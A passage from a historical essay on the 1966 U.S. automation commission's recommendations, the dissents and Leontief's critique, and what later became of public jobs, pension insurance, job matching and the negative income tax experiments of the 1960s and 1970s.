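| Computerized job matching | A national network would list vacancies and job seekers | "Within reason" |
| Federal employment service | Washington would run the employment offices that it paid for and the states managed | None |
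| Relocation aid | Experimental grants and loans for moving to a new job would become permanent | None |
| National goals body | Private citizens would forecast social trends, discuss goals and evaluate progress | None |

The education program was the broadest. Besides the two extra years, the commission wanted universal high school graduation, an end to financial barriers at university, and full-year preschool for every deprived child aged three to five. The government estimated that the preschool program alone would require at least 100,000 more classrooms and 133,000 more teachers by 1970.

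Job matching was closer to being ready. Under one version, employers could search the details of job seekers across the country from terminals on their own premises, while job seekers used the network through an employment office, union or private agency. Studies for the commission had found the system technically feasible. The members could not agree on whether the U.S. Employment Service or a new corporation under joint public and private ownership should own it, so they left the choice open.

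The commission asked much less of employers. It noted that the United States was the only industrialized country where a company could close a large plant without notice, but merely urged companies to give as much notice as possible. It preferred to leave such matters to management and unions because each workplace is different.

The Auto Workers had proposed a stronger measure, which the report describes in a footnote. Companies could already subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Under the union's proposal, half of this credit would go into a government trust fund, which would pay for retraining, moving costs or lost pension rights if the company displaced workers. After five years the company would get back whatever remained, so it would save money by avoiding layoffs. This was one of the few ideas in the report with its own source of money. The commission referred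 it to the Treasury and the Council of Economic Advisers for study instead of adopting it.

### Where the members disagreed

All fourteen members signed the report, but some added comments. The three union leaders, joined by Hoffman and Young, accepted most of the analysis but regretted the lack of a "tone of urgency". They thought the remaining obstacles were political. They argued that the country acted quickly when it faced a military threat and should treat unemployment and poverty just as urgently.

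Sporn and Haggerty objected that the commission had dwelt on technology's problems and given too little credit to its benefits. They still wanted vigorous programs for displaced workers "without delay", partly because people who felt secure would be less likely to resist new machines. Both men opposed federal control of the employment service. Sporn argued that states that ran it well could serve as examples for those that ran it badly, whereas a single federal service might be uniformly mediocre.

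The commission divided most sharply over planning. It favored a permanent body of distinguished private citizens to monitor social change and set out the country's alternatives, though it did not endorse a specific form. Sporn saw this as a denial of the "essence of a free society". He wrote that temporary commissions could be useful, but that a select group should not permanently evaluate the nation's performance, because Congress, business, unions and universities already debated national goals.

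The three union leaders, joined by Bell and Young, thought the same proposal was too weak. They wanted national economic planning like that of several western European countries. Under a voluntary plan, government, business, labor and other groups would agree on forecasts and priorities, and each company and agency would then use these to make its own decisions.

Both business and labor members opposed some proposals. The commission wanted the regional Federal Reserve banks to lead economic development in declining areas. Sporn dismissed its ideas on the subject as "bromidic prescriptions", and the union leaders thought Federal Reserve districts were the wrong units for the task.

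Working hours were the one subject on which the commission recorded no positions, although Johnson had specially asked it to consider the proper length of the working day, week, year and lifetime. The question was serious because union leaders on Kennedy's advisory committee had threatened in 1962 to seek a general cut in hours. After many hours of research and debate, the members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation, and they unanimously decided that it was no use documenting their differences. Congress therefore learned that the commission was divided, but not what the options were or who supported them.

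### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a similar commission for horses, appointed in 1907, when the first cars were on the roads. Its staff would have found that the number of working horses had always grown and that horses were eating better and working shorter hours. They would have projected these trends forward and calculated how much demand had to rise to keep every horse employed.

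About 20 million horses were at work in the United States in 1910, before cars, trucks and tractors took over. The economy kept growing, and so did the need for transport and farm work, but machines met that need more cheaply, so more government spending could not have kept the horses in work. Statistics would even have shown that output per horse had risen sharply, since farms produced more with fewer horses.

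Leontief's fable challenges the phrase "jobs, not work". Technology may well leave plenty of work to do, but employers will not necessarily hire people to do it. Leontief pointed out that any horses who owned stocks, bonds or land would have gone on prospering. He thought the main question was how the country divides its income between people who live by their labor and people who own the machines, land and other capital. As machines do more tasks at lower cost, workers may lose bargaining power, and their incomes may come to depend more on their votes.

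The commission treated productivity gains as something for the whole nation to share. It calculated that over twenty years these gains could either raise average earnings from $3,181 to $5,802, shorten the working week to 22 hours, or lower the retirement age to 38. It did not ask whether the gains would reach workers at all if the owners of the machines had the first claim on them.

Leontief blamed this omission on the commission's "relentless determination" to reach a general agreement. The members did leave out working hours, a subject that divided them. But the desire for agreement cannot fully explain why they left out ownership. They were free to write what they liked in their signed comments, and even the union leaders did not raise the question of who owned the machines. They may have left it out because they did not think of it as part of the problem.

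He made two other criticisms of the diagnosis. The first was that the commission carefully avoided the term "technological unemployment", though the term appears once, in the opening of the chapter on unemployment. The second, stronger criticism was that extra demand creates jobs only if it does not all go into higher wages and prices, and that the government's voluntary 3.2 percent limit on wage increases was not working. The commission discussed inflation and hoped that training would ease it, but had no policy for wages or prices.

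The commission had dissolved by the time the review appeared, but its report contains a good reply. When demand rose in 1964 and 1965, employers hired people from the back of the hiring line, which had not happened with horses. Workers could move between industries and learn new tasks. No machine could do most human jobs, and studies of how inventions spread suggested that none would within ten years, the only period Congress had asked about.

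There was also plenty left for people to do. A study that the commission cited had priced the national goals set by an earlier commission under Eisenhower. It estimated that even if the economy grew by 4 percent a year, the country would be $150 billion short of meeting them all in 1975. Akst recounts that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, similarly argued at the time that the world's problems were those of scarcity, not of "intolerable abundance".

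This reply is convincing for the ten years in question, but it does not refute Leontief's argument in principle. Scarcity did not keep horses in work, because trucks replaced them while there were still plenty of goods to haul. The commission had good evidence that human labor was not about to lose its value in the same way, but it had no argument that this could never happen.

Leontief and the commission were much closer on remedies. He called its proposals "imaginative and comprehensive" and wrote that an income floor could by itself offset the effect of labor-saving machines on labor's share of national income. He thought the commission had reached some of the right answers without asking the most important questions.

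### The five questions

The public jobs program comes closest to a plan.

| Question | Public jobs | Income floor | Job matching and a federal employment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A federal funding agency pays; states, local governments, nonprofits and federal agencies hire | Congress studies; the Treasury would pay | The U.S. Employment Service, or a new corporation for the network |
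| Legal authority? | The Employment Act's promise of jobs and existing antipoverty programs as models | A new law, with no draft | No draft law |
| Money? | About $2 billion to start, with no source named | $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, with no choice between them | No amount |
| Date or signal? | Five years, expanding with experience and labor market conditions | In stages, as needed to offset fiscal drag | None |
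| Who checks? | Researchers would study the hard-core unemployed, but nobody would audit the program | Nobody named | Nobody named |

This is more than the reports of 1955 and 1962 or the Triple Revolution memorandum offered. A congressional committee could have written a bill for public jobs from the commission's description, and parts of the wider program did become law years later. The proposal for an income floor was much less complete, since its highest cost estimate was ten times its lowest. Conversable Economist likewise criticizes many of the recommendations, such as improving "the general quality of education", for stating a goal but not a way to reach it.

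The commission also came close to setting a trigger, which would have needed both a threshold and a specified response. It gave a target of 3.5 percent unemployment by the beginning of 1967, but did not say what should happen if the country missed it. It suggested tying public jobs to local unemployment without saying how high a town's rate had to be before the jobs began.

The proposed body on national goals was the only one that might have checked progress on the whole program, since its tasks included evaluating the nation's performance. Sporn wanted to stop this proposal more than any other, and the commission never settled who would appoint the body's members or pay for its work.

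## What became of the commission's proposals after 1966

The automation commission gave its report to President Johnson on February 3, 1966. Congress later enacted several measures that the commission had recommended, including public jobs and insurance for private pensions. In most cases, however, others had proposed the measure first, and Congress acted because of a later event.

### A report on unemployment in the middle of a boom

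In April 1965, when unemployment was 4.7 percent, two congressional subcommittees questioned officials and economists about jobs, including Garth Mangum, the commission's executive secretary. Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania worried at the hearings that federal stimulus might be too weak to stop unemployment from rising early in 1966 (U.S. Congress, *1965 Manpower Report of the President*, 1965). Instead the rate kept falling. It was 3.8 percent in the month the commission reported (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss the Fears of 1964*, 2014).

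Officials were now more worried about inflation. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in December 1965, and Johnson wanted to restore part of a tax on cars to help pay for the war in Vietnam. Consumer prices rose about 3 percent in 1966, compared with less than 2 percent the year before. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, acknowledged the boom in an introduction to the report but wrote that the basic recommendations "have not been altered by the turn of recent events".

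Newspapers concentrated on the income floor. *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S* (The Press, 1966), an Associated Press story printed in New Zealand, opened with a guaranteed minimum income for every American family and predicted that many of the commission's findings would cause controversy. It also mentioned that Johnson's economic report, a month earlier, had called the idea worthy of further study. The commission itself had asked for little more than further study in its chapter on income.

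Johnson was occupied with other matters in early 1966. On January 26, in *Remarks at the Signing of the Economic Report for 1966*, Johnson (1966) thanked his economic advisers for "bringing such good times to all the American people". On February 5, two days after the commission reported, he wrote to one of its members, the union leader Walter Reuther. In the letter, held in the archive file *President Lyndon B. Johnson, correspondence* (1966), he praised Reuther's support for rebuilding the cities and did not mention the report. He was answering a telegram about cities, so the omission proves little. Over the following week Reuther wrote to him in favor of a redwood national park and lower car prices.

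The same file contains better evidence of where the commission's ideas came from. On January 31 Nat Weinberg, an economist at Reuther's union, the United Auto Workers, sent Reuther a list of points to raise with reporters. The list included pension insurance, a federal employment service and stronger enforcement of the ban on job discrimination. Weinberg described only the plan to use part of companies' tax credit for new equipment to help displaced workers as "wholly new". The union had written that plan, so Weinberg was not a neutral judge. But the union had already asked for pension insurance, relocation aid and a stronger employment service in a paper for Johnson dated January 2, 1964, a year before the commission first met.

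The new idea failed quickly. Congress suspended the tax credit in the autumn of 1966 to cool the economy, and when it restored the credit in 1967, it did not add a fund for displaced workers.

The country nearly met the commission's first recommendation, an unemployment rate of 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. Johnson's economic message of early 1967, published by The American Presidency Project, put the rate at just under 4 percent. Since early 1961, unemployment had dropped from 5 to 2 percent for white men and from nearly 12 to less than 5 percent for Black men, which supports the commission's view that strong demand helps the workers employers hire last. The overall rate reached 3.5 percent in 1968, and by then war spending had pushed inflation above 4 percent.

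### Public jobs, 1967–1981

The commission wanted a permanent program of public jobs for people whom employers passed over even in good years. Clark tried to start one in 1967 with a $2.8 billion amendment to the antipoverty bill. The administration opposed it, and the Senate voted it down. Johnson instead subsidized private companies that hired and trained the long-term unemployed. In 1968 another of his commissions, which had studied the previous summer's riots, asked for a million new public jobs within three years. Johnson did not adopt that proposal either.

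Congress came to support public jobs during the next recession. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent at the end of 1969 to about 6 percent a year later. In December 1970 President Nixon vetoed a bill that included public jobs, saying it would trap people in permanent, subsidized work. Seven months later, with unemployment still near 6 percent, he signed the Emergency Employment Act of 1971, which provided $2.25 billion over two years for state and local governments to hire unemployed people. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin was the act's main Senate sponsor, and mayors and unions lobbied for it.

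The act had the trigger that the commission's proposal lacked. Most of the money became available when national unemployment had been at least 4.5 percent for three months in a row, and the program was to stop making new commitments after three months below that level. A smaller fund served areas where the local rate was at least 6 percent.

The trigger also shows how much the act differed from the commission's proposal. Unemployment was 3.8 percent in February 1966, when the commission made its proposal, so the act's main program could not have operated then. The commission wanted to help people who would still need jobs after general demand had lowered unemployment as far as it could, while Congress in 1971 wanted to help people who had lost jobs in a recession. Most of those hired under the act had finished high school. The recession is enough to explain the act, and the commission's report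 was by then five years old.

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 had a different purpose from the commission's jobs proposal. It gave states and cities control of federal training programs, as Nixon wanted, and kept public jobs, as congressional Democrats wanted. After a deep recession began, Congress added a second jobs program at the end of 1974, and President Carter expanded it in 1977. At their peak in 1978, the two programs employed more than 700,000 people, well above the 500,000 the commission had suggested as a first stage.

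Some cities soon used the program's federal money to pay workers they would have employed anyway, a problem the commission had foreseen. Congress tightened the rules in 1978. The Reagan administration ended the public jobs in 1981, and a new training law replaced the whole act in 1982.

Congress took up the idea of an "employer of last resort" separately. Representative Augustus Hawkins of California introduced a bill in 1974 that would have given people a right to a job, enforceable in court. The version that passed in 1978, the Humphrey–Hawkins Act, set a goal of 4 percent unemployment by 1983 but guaranteed nobody a job. Unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 1983.

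### Pension insurance, 1963–1974

Pension insurance is the clearest case of a commission proposal that became lasting law. The campaign for it began when Studebaker closed its car plant in December 1963. According to a paper in *President Lyndon B. Johnson, correspondence*, about 4,000 workers between 40 and 59 had earned the right to a pension, but the fund ran short after paying those 60 or older. The younger workers, some of whom had worked for the company for 40 years, received about 13 cents for each dollar they were owed.

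The union proposed a federal insurance fund like the one that protects bank deposits. Every pension plan would have to pay a small premium to qualify for its tax advantages. On December 24, 1963, the labor-management committee that Kennedy had created said the idea deserved "serious study", and a cabinet committee had already said the same. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana introduced a bill in 1964. The commission's 1966 recommendation to study the idea repeated what both committees had said more than two years earlier.

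The Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on Hartke's bill in August 1966 but did not approve it. In 1967 Senator Jacob Javits, who had called for an automation commission in 1963, introduced a broader pension bill. He and Senator Harrison Williams of New Jersey, supported by the auto and steel unions, spent several years collecting evidence about workers who had lost their pensions. President Ford signed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act on September 2, 1974. The act created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which still pays pensions, up to a legal limit, when a plan fails. The corporation initially charged most plans $1 a year per member.

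Studebaker, the unions and a few senators are enough to explain this law, without the commission. A company can also abandon its pension plan for reasons unrelated to automation, and Congress insured all such losses, whatever their cause.

### Finding work, moving and unemployment benefits

The federal-state employment service was already testing computers when the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress recommended a national network to match workers with jobs. A footnote in the commission's report describes an experiment in California and plans for another across state lines. In 1968 the service opened a job bank in Baltimore, and Congress told the secretary of labor to develop computerized matching. Job banks spread to most large cities within a few years.

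The early job banks were much simpler than the network the commission had proposed. A computer printed a daily list of vacancies, and employment office staff searched it by hand. Employers had no terminals for looking up job seekers across the country. America's Job Bank, a national service roughly like the proposed network, went online in 1995 and closed in 2007, after private websites had taken over much of its work.

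The commission had also said that the federal government could begin by listing all its own vacancies with the employment service. In June 1971, Nixon ordered federal agencies and many government contractors to list their vacancies, to help veterans returning from Vietnam.

The employment service never became a federal agency. The federal government still provides most of the money and the states still run the offices, as they did in 1966. Relocation aid did not become a general program either. The experiments the commission wanted to make permanent ended around 1969, and later laws covered moving costs only for narrower groups, such as workers who lost their jobs to imports.

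The commission had more success with unemployment benefits. Its 1965 letter to Congress had asked for federal benefit standards and a permanent program for the long-term unemployed. The House and Senate both passed bills in 1966, but they could not agree on the standards, and the legislation died. In 1970 Congress enacted the permanent program, which Nixon had proposed the year before, but it never adopted the federal standards. The program gave people up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits passed a set level, nationally or in their state. The temporary extensions Congress had passed in the recessions of 1958 and 1961 were a closer model for the program than the commission's letter.

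Some states held their own inquiries into automation. *Danger! Automation at Work* (Karp, 1967) reports the findings of a commission that the Illinois legislature created. Its members visited factories and offices with automated equipment and held hearings on meatpacking, banking, insurance and job training. They found that technological change had made meatpacking plants obsolete and reduced work on the railroads and in coal mines. They criticized employers for contributing too little to retraining, and said the federal retraining act and the state's vocational schools were not keeping up with industry.

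The Illinois commission made 22 recommendations. It wanted to change the financing of job programs to involve local authorities more closely, but the national commission wanted the federal government to take over the states' employment offices. Federal policy moved toward local control in 1973, as the Illinois commission had wanted, but Nixon had his own reasons for supporting it. It is unclear how many of the 22 recommendations Illinois adopted.

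### Social accounts and national goals

The commission's most plausible influence was on social accounts, which were meant to help officials compare the full costs and benefits of policies, including effects that ordinary economic statistics leave out. On March 1, 1966, four weeks after receiving the report, Johnson told the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop better social statistics. The department appointed a panel of experts, and one of its chairmen, Daniel Bell, had served on the commission.

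The department published the result, *Toward a Social Report*, in January 1969, days before Johnson left office. It examined health, poverty, crime, education and other conditions, and recommended regular reports like it. Bell connects the two projects, but other social scientists were also working on such measures in 1966, including a group studying the social effects of the space program. A bill from Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota would have required an annual social report and created a council of social advisers. It passed the Senate in 1970 and 1972 but never passed the House. The government published three volumes of social statistics between 1974 and 1980, but they did not include the policy judgments that social accounts were supposed to support.

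Nixon created a National Goals Research Staff in July 1969, at the urging of his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its tasks closely resembled those the commission had suggested for a body on national goals. The commission had wanted private citizens to do this work, because a government that controlled the forecasts might suppress them for political reasons, but Nixon put the staff in the White House. The staff published one report, in July 1970, and then disbanded.

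Congress did create a permanent body for the narrower subject of employment. The 1973 training act turned an advisory committee set up in 1962 into a national commission, which held hearings and evaluated federal job programs. Congress made the commission independent of the Labor Department in 1978, and it closed in 1995.

### Fourteen years of free schooling

The automation commission proposed two years of free public education after high school, as a commission under President Truman had in 1947. Congress never enacted it, but states and cities built hundreds of community colleges in the 1960s and 1970s, many of them cheap and some free. In 1972 Congress created what are now called Pell Grants, which helped students from poorer families pay tuition, whereas the automation commission had wanted to abolish tuition for those two years. President Obama proposed free community college in 2015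 and President Biden did in 2021. Congress passed neither proposal, but some states have introduced their own programs.

### Were the proposals shelved?

The table leaves out the income floor, which has a longer history of its own.

| Proposal | Outcome | Year | Who pushed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 3.5% by early 1967 | Reached late, with high war spending | 1968 | Johnson and Congress |
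| Permanent public jobs | Temporary programs, ended in 1981 | 1971, 1973 | Nelson and other Democrats, mayors, unions |
| Study of pension insurance | Full insurance program, still running | 1974 | Javits, Williams, Hartke, auto and steel unions |
| Long-term unemployment benefits | Permanent program with a trigger | 1970 | Nixon administration |
| Federal standards for unemployment benefits | Failed in Congress | 1966 | Johnson administration, unions |
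| Computerized job matching | Simpler job banks | From 1968 | Labor Department and states |
| Federal employment service | Never enacted | – | Unions |
| Permanent relocation aid | Experiments ended; aid for narrower groups | About 1969 | Labor Department |
| Social accounts | One social report, then statistics only | 1969 | Health, Education, and Welfare officials; Bell |
| Citizens' body on national goals | White House staff that lasted a year | 1969–70 | Nixon and Moynihan |
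| Fourteen years of free schooling | Grants for poorer students instead | 1972 | Pell |
| Tax credit fund for displaced workers | Never enacted | – | Auto Workers |
| Stronger enforcement against job discrimination | Federal agency gained the power to sue employers | 1972 | Civil rights organizations |

The government shelved the commission's proposals for a tax credit fund and a federal employment service, and largely shelved free schooling. But Congress went further on pension insurance than the commission had asked, and the government tried public jobs on a large scale for ten years before abandoning them. Jerry Prout's 2023 article, republished by the history website Bunk, is therefore wrong about pension insurance and misleading about public jobs when it says the proposals were "ultimately shelved amid economic shifts and political caution". The same applies to Frazier's description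 of a long line of reports on work and technology as "quietly shelved".

The word describes the report better than the proposals. Bowen and Mangum tried to keep the report in circulation with a 170-page paperback, *Automation and economic progress* (1966), but each of the later laws had its own sponsors and causes. The commission may still have made some of these ideas more respectable, since business executives and union presidents had signed the same list, but this is hard to prove or rule out. There is a stronger case that ideas on the list survived when somebody in Congress or a federal department worked on them for years, as Javits did with pensions. The commission could not do that because it dissolved soon after reporting.

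## Income experiments and the failed attempt to enact an income floor

The automation commission did little more than ask Congress to study an income floor, but the idea advanced much further than most of the commission's firmer proposals. By 1980 the federal government had spent about $110 million on experiments that guaranteed families an income and recorded how much they worked. President Nixon sent Congress a detailed bill for a national floor in 1969. The House passed versions of it twice, but the Senate rejected them.

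### How a negative income tax works

The experiments and Nixon's bill both used a negative income tax. The government sets a yearly guarantee, for a family with no earnings, and the rate at which earnings reduce it:

payment = guarantee − (rate × earnings)

Suppose the guarantee is $3,000 and the rate is 50 percent. A family that earns $2,000 loses $1,000 of its payment, so it receives $2,000 and has $4,000 in all.

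| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

Payments stop when earnings reach the guarantee divided by the rate, which here is $6,000. A lower rate lets families keep more of what they earn but brings many more families into the program. At 30 percent, a $3,000 guarantee would pay something to every family earning less than $10,000, when the typical American family had an income of about $7,500. At 70 percent, payments would stop at about $4,300, but a parent who took a job would keep only 30 cents of each dollar. No combination of guarantee and rate provides a generous floor, a strong reason to work and a low cost.

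Economists expected a negative income tax to reduce work, but they did not know by how much. A family with more money can afford to work less (the income effect). Because the payment shrinks as earnings rise, the family also gains less from each hour of work (the substitution effect).

For workers who lose their jobs to machines, the formula has an advantage over most proposals of the 1960s. If a father loses a $6,000 job, his family's payment automatically rises from nothing to $3,000. No official has to decide whether automation was the cause or forecast which jobs will disappear.

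### The four experiments

The Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran Johnson's War on Poverty, proposed a national negative income tax in October 1965, at an estimated cost of $4.7 billion a year. *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives two main reasons the plan was not accepted: the rising cost of the Vietnam War and the fear that huge numbers of people would stop working. Existing welfare programs excluded most able-bodied men, so nobody had good data on how they would respond to such payments. In 1966 the Office of Economic Opportunity began planning an experiment, convinced that Congress would accept the plan if the evidence was reassuring.

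Economists in and around the government were the main supporters of the experiments. The political scientist Hugh Heclo observed that no politician, interest group or citizens' lobby had pressed for them, according to Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, an overview of a 1986 conference.

The researchers randomly assigned low-income families to a negative income tax or a control group, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the payments. More than 4,900 of about 8,750 families received an income guarantee, and none had to look for work in return. Most took part for three years. A quarter of the families in Seattle and Denver took part for five, and officials promised about 200 families payments for twenty years but ended that part of the experiment in 1980.

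The table gives the design of each experiment and the difference in weekly hours worked between families with a guarantee and the control group. A range means the result varied by race or region.

| | New Jersey and Pennsylvania | Rural Iowa and North Carolina | Gary, Indiana | Seattle and Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1968–72 | 1969–73 | 1971–74 | 1971–82 |
| Families | 1,357 | 809 | 1,799 | 4,800 |
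| Guarantee, as share of poverty line | 50–125% | 50–100% | 77–101% | 90–135% |
| Rate | 30–70% | 30–70% | 40–60% | 50–80% |
| Husbands' hours | −6% to +2% | −8% to −1% | −3% | −5% |
| Wives' hours | −55% to +2% | −31% to −20% | +1% | −15% |
| Single mothers' hours | None enrolled | Too few to analyze | −26% | −12% |

Each experiment had its own purpose. The first covered only two-parent families, because the designers most wanted to know whether working men would quit. The rural one included farmers and some older people. All the families in Gary were Black, and most had one parent. Some families there also received child care subsidies, and some in Seattle and Denver were offered job counseling and help paying for education.

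The percentage reductions for wives look large partly because many wives had no job or worked few hours. The 55 percent drop among Hispanic wives in New Jersey and Pennsylvania was 1.9 hours a week. For a guarantee near the poverty line and a 50 percent benefit-reduction rate, the federal health and welfare department estimated average reductions of about 2 hours a week for husbands, 2.5 for wives and 2.8 for single mothers. Gary Burtless, an economist who surveyed all four experiments, calculated average reductions of 7 percent for men and 17 percent for women.

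Some of the measured reduction came from underreporting, because families received larger payments if they hid part of their earnings. Young people also worked less, but they spent nearly all of that time in school instead. The researchers found no sign that families wasted the money and little change in what they bought.

Small reductions in hours could still make a national program expensive. According to Munnell, Burtless estimated that lower earnings would cancel 40 to 58 percent of the extra money paid to two-parent families and 16 to 20 percent of the extra money paid to single mothers. A guarantee at the poverty line with a moderate rate would have cost about $60 billion a year more than existing welfare and food stamps. A higher rate would have cut the extra cost to about $20 billion.

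Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalyzed the data on two-parent families and argued that the original researchers had underestimated the reduction in work. They found that the New Jersey researchers had based their main results on only 693 of the 1,357 families, leaving out couples who separated and people who missed too many interviews. With the full sample, women's hours fell by 36 percent, though men's still did not change significantly. In Denver, hours fell by 21 percent for women and 10 percent for men.

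These are large percentages, but even the reduction for men in Denver was about 173 hours a year, or a little over three hours a week. The new estimates make a national program look more expensive than the old ones, but they do not support the fear that most recipients would stop working.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The government began to consider a national program before it had these results. In January 1968 Johnson appointed a commission on income maintenance, chaired by the railroad executive Ben Heineman. In November 1969 the Heineman commission recommended a negative income tax that would start at $2,400 a year for a family of four. Johnson had left office by then, and Nixon did not endorse the recommendation because he had announced his own plan in August.

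Nixon's Family Assistance Plan would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with children. The family could earn $720 without losing any benefits, and would then lose 50 cents in benefits for each further dollar earned, so payments would stop when earnings reached $3,920. The guarantee was less than half the poverty line. The plan would still have been a major change, because it would have covered millions of families with a working father, and most welfare programs excluded these families.

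Adults able to work would have had to register for jobs or training, with exceptions such as mothers of young children. Nixon said his plan was therefore not a guaranteed income.

The House passed the bill in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. A revised version passed the House in June 1971 by 288 to 132. In October 1972 the Senate refused to adopt it, and the final law left out the floor for families.

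Liberals attacked the plan because they thought $1,600 was far too little, and the National Welfare Rights Organization, a group of welfare recipients, wanted $5,500. Many conservatives objected to paying people who could work. In a study summarized by Munnell, Dennis Coyle and Aaron Wildavsky concluded that the plan failed because these groups refused to compromise. The political scientist Lawrence Mead thought the politicians had misjudged the public, which was willing to support needy people but expected them to work if they could.

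The Finance Committee also found that the bill, which its supporters presented as a way to encourage work, could sometimes discourage it. Many poor families received food stamps, subsidized housing or free medical care as well as cash, and each of these benefits shrank or ended as earnings rose. If a mother earned one more dollar and lost 50 cents of her cash payment, 25 cents of her housing subsidy and 5 cents in payroll tax, she would keep only 20 cents. At some levels of earnings, a raise could leave a family worse off.

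The Office of Economic Opportunity brought the experiments into the debate too early. In 1970 it released preliminary figures from New Jersey and reported no evidence that the payments had significantly reduced work, although the last families had enrolled only in October 1969. GAO officials told the Senate that the figures were premature and inconclusive, and later results did show a reduction. Supporters of the bill kept citing the early figures anyway, but Coyle and Wildavsky found that the figures had little influence on the outcome.

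The agency had started the New Jersey experiment to persuade Congress, but the final report appeared in 1973, a year after the Senate had rejected the plan for the last time.

The Family Assistance Plan answered the five questions much better than the earlier proposals. The bill named the federal department that would run the program and gave it legal authority. Officials estimated the cost in 1970 at $5.5 billion, which the federal budget would cover. Payments would start or rise when a family's earnings fell, and government auditors could check the program as they checked others. The plan failed because it did not have enough votes in the Senate, which shows that a complete proposal can also fail.

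### Divorce in Seattle and Denver

President Carter tried again in 1977 with the Better Jobs and Income Act, which combined cash payments with a work requirement and public jobs at an estimated gross cost of $31.1 billion. While Congress was considering it, a different result from the experiments attracted attention. Among white and Black couples in Seattle and Denver, those with a guarantee were breaking up 40 to 60 percent more often than those without one.

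Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, the sociologists who made this estimate, attributed the increase in breakups to the guarantee a separated wife could claim on her own, which gave her a way to leave a bad marriage. By that reasoning, the most generous plans should have caused the most separations, but the pattern was closer to the opposite. By one estimate, among white couples enrolled for five years, the lowest guarantee raised the breakup rate in the first three years by 63 percent and the highest raised it by 18 percent.

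Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had promoted the Family Assistance Plan as Nixon's adviser and was now a senator from New York, said in a 1978 Senate speech that the finding had led him to question his earlier support for a negative income tax. He held hearings on the experiments that November. Congress had already adjourned without acting on Carter's bill, which faced strong objections to its cost.

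Moynihan then asked GAO to examine whether officials had hidden the result to protect Carter's bill. GAO concluded that the department had disclosed it slowly and incompletely because of poor management, not deliberately. Most of the experts GAO consulted doubted that the result applied to the rest of the country.

*A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) disputed the finding itself. The economist Glen Cain had presented the argument at the 1986 conference. The reanalysis left out couples without children, whom Congress would probably have excluded, separated families who received only cash from those who also received job counseling or education, and used all five years of data for families enrolled that long. Most of the effect disappeared, and what remained was small and inconsistent.

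Tuma replied that Cain's own figures still showed breakups rising by 17 percent among white couples and 31 percent among Black couples who received only cash. She argued that these effects were worth noticing and that they were not statistically significant because Cain had divided the sample into small groups. Her objection was reasonable, since a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small sample, but it could not establish that the effect was real.

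The newer reanalysis offers a better explanation. Riddell and Riddell separated the two cities and found that the payments appeared to raise the share of couples who split up by 7 percentage points in Seattle but had no significant effect in Denver. They also found that random assignment had probably failed in Seattle. The whole control group there enrolled in December 1970, but half of the families with a guarantee enrolled between August and October 1971, after Boeing had laid off much of its workforce and local unemployment had reached 14 percent. Men in the two groups had very different earnings before the payments began.

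The Seattle comparison therefore mixes the effect of the payments with the effects of other differences between the families. Moynihan could not have known this in 1978, but he relied on a result from one experiment that was not designed to study marriage.

### Did lawmakers misread the results?

In *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024), Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who supports basic income, returns to an argument he first made in 2005, that the press and politicians misunderstood the experiments. He thinks they treated any reduction in work as a failure, although every economist had expected one and the question was how large it would be. The average amount of work could fall because people took longer to find their next job, but many readers imagined that recipients had given up work for good.

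The researchers made misunderstanding more likely. In 1981 GAO found that nobody had combined the results of the four experiments, and it recommended a plain-language summary for members of Congress. By the 1986 conference, the final reports on Gary and on Seattle and Denver were still hard to obtain.

There is also a good case that lawmakers understood the results well enough. The economist Robert Reischauer argued at the conference that most voters thought welfare cost too much and went to people who could work. The experiments showed that a guaranteed income would lead recipients to work less, and that taxpayers would bear the cost. A voter who objected to this on principle had no reason to change position if work fell by 7 percent rather than 30. Richard Nathan, who had helped develop the Family Assistance Plan, came to believe that it was a mistake because it depended so heavily on the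 negative income tax.

Widerquist is right about people who expected a mass withdrawal from work, because no experiment showed one, but he is less convincing about Congress as a whole. Lawmakers worried about the cost with good reason, since 40 to 58 percent of the extra payments to two-parent families was lost. They misread the evidence on divorce most badly.

### What Congress enacted instead

Although the 1972 law left out Nixon's income floor for families, it created Supplemental Security Income, a national income floor for people who are over 65, blind or disabled. The program began in 1974 and still exists.

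In 1975 Congress added the Earned Income Tax Credit, which Senator Russell Long, a leading opponent of the Family Assistance Plan, had championed. It originally gave low-income parents 10 cents for each dollar they earned, up to $400 a year, and shrank as their earnings rose further. A family with no earnings received nothing, whereas a negative income tax would have paid it the most.

Congress thus guaranteed an income to people it did not expect to work and supplemented the wages of people who worked. Healthy working-age adults who could not find a job, the group technological unemployment would affect most, received only limited help such as food stamps and temporary unemployment benefits.

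### Manitoba's unfinished experiment

Canada's federal government and the province of Manitoba ran a similar experiment, called Mincome, from 1974 to 1978. It included a randomized trial in Winnipeg and a smaller rural one. In the town of Dauphin, every low-income family could apply, so researchers could have studied how a guaranteed income affects a whole community.

The governments set the budget in dollars before inflation rose, and both governments changed before the experiment ended. When the payments stopped, no money was left for analysis. Officials never issued a final report, and most of the records went to the national archives on paper.

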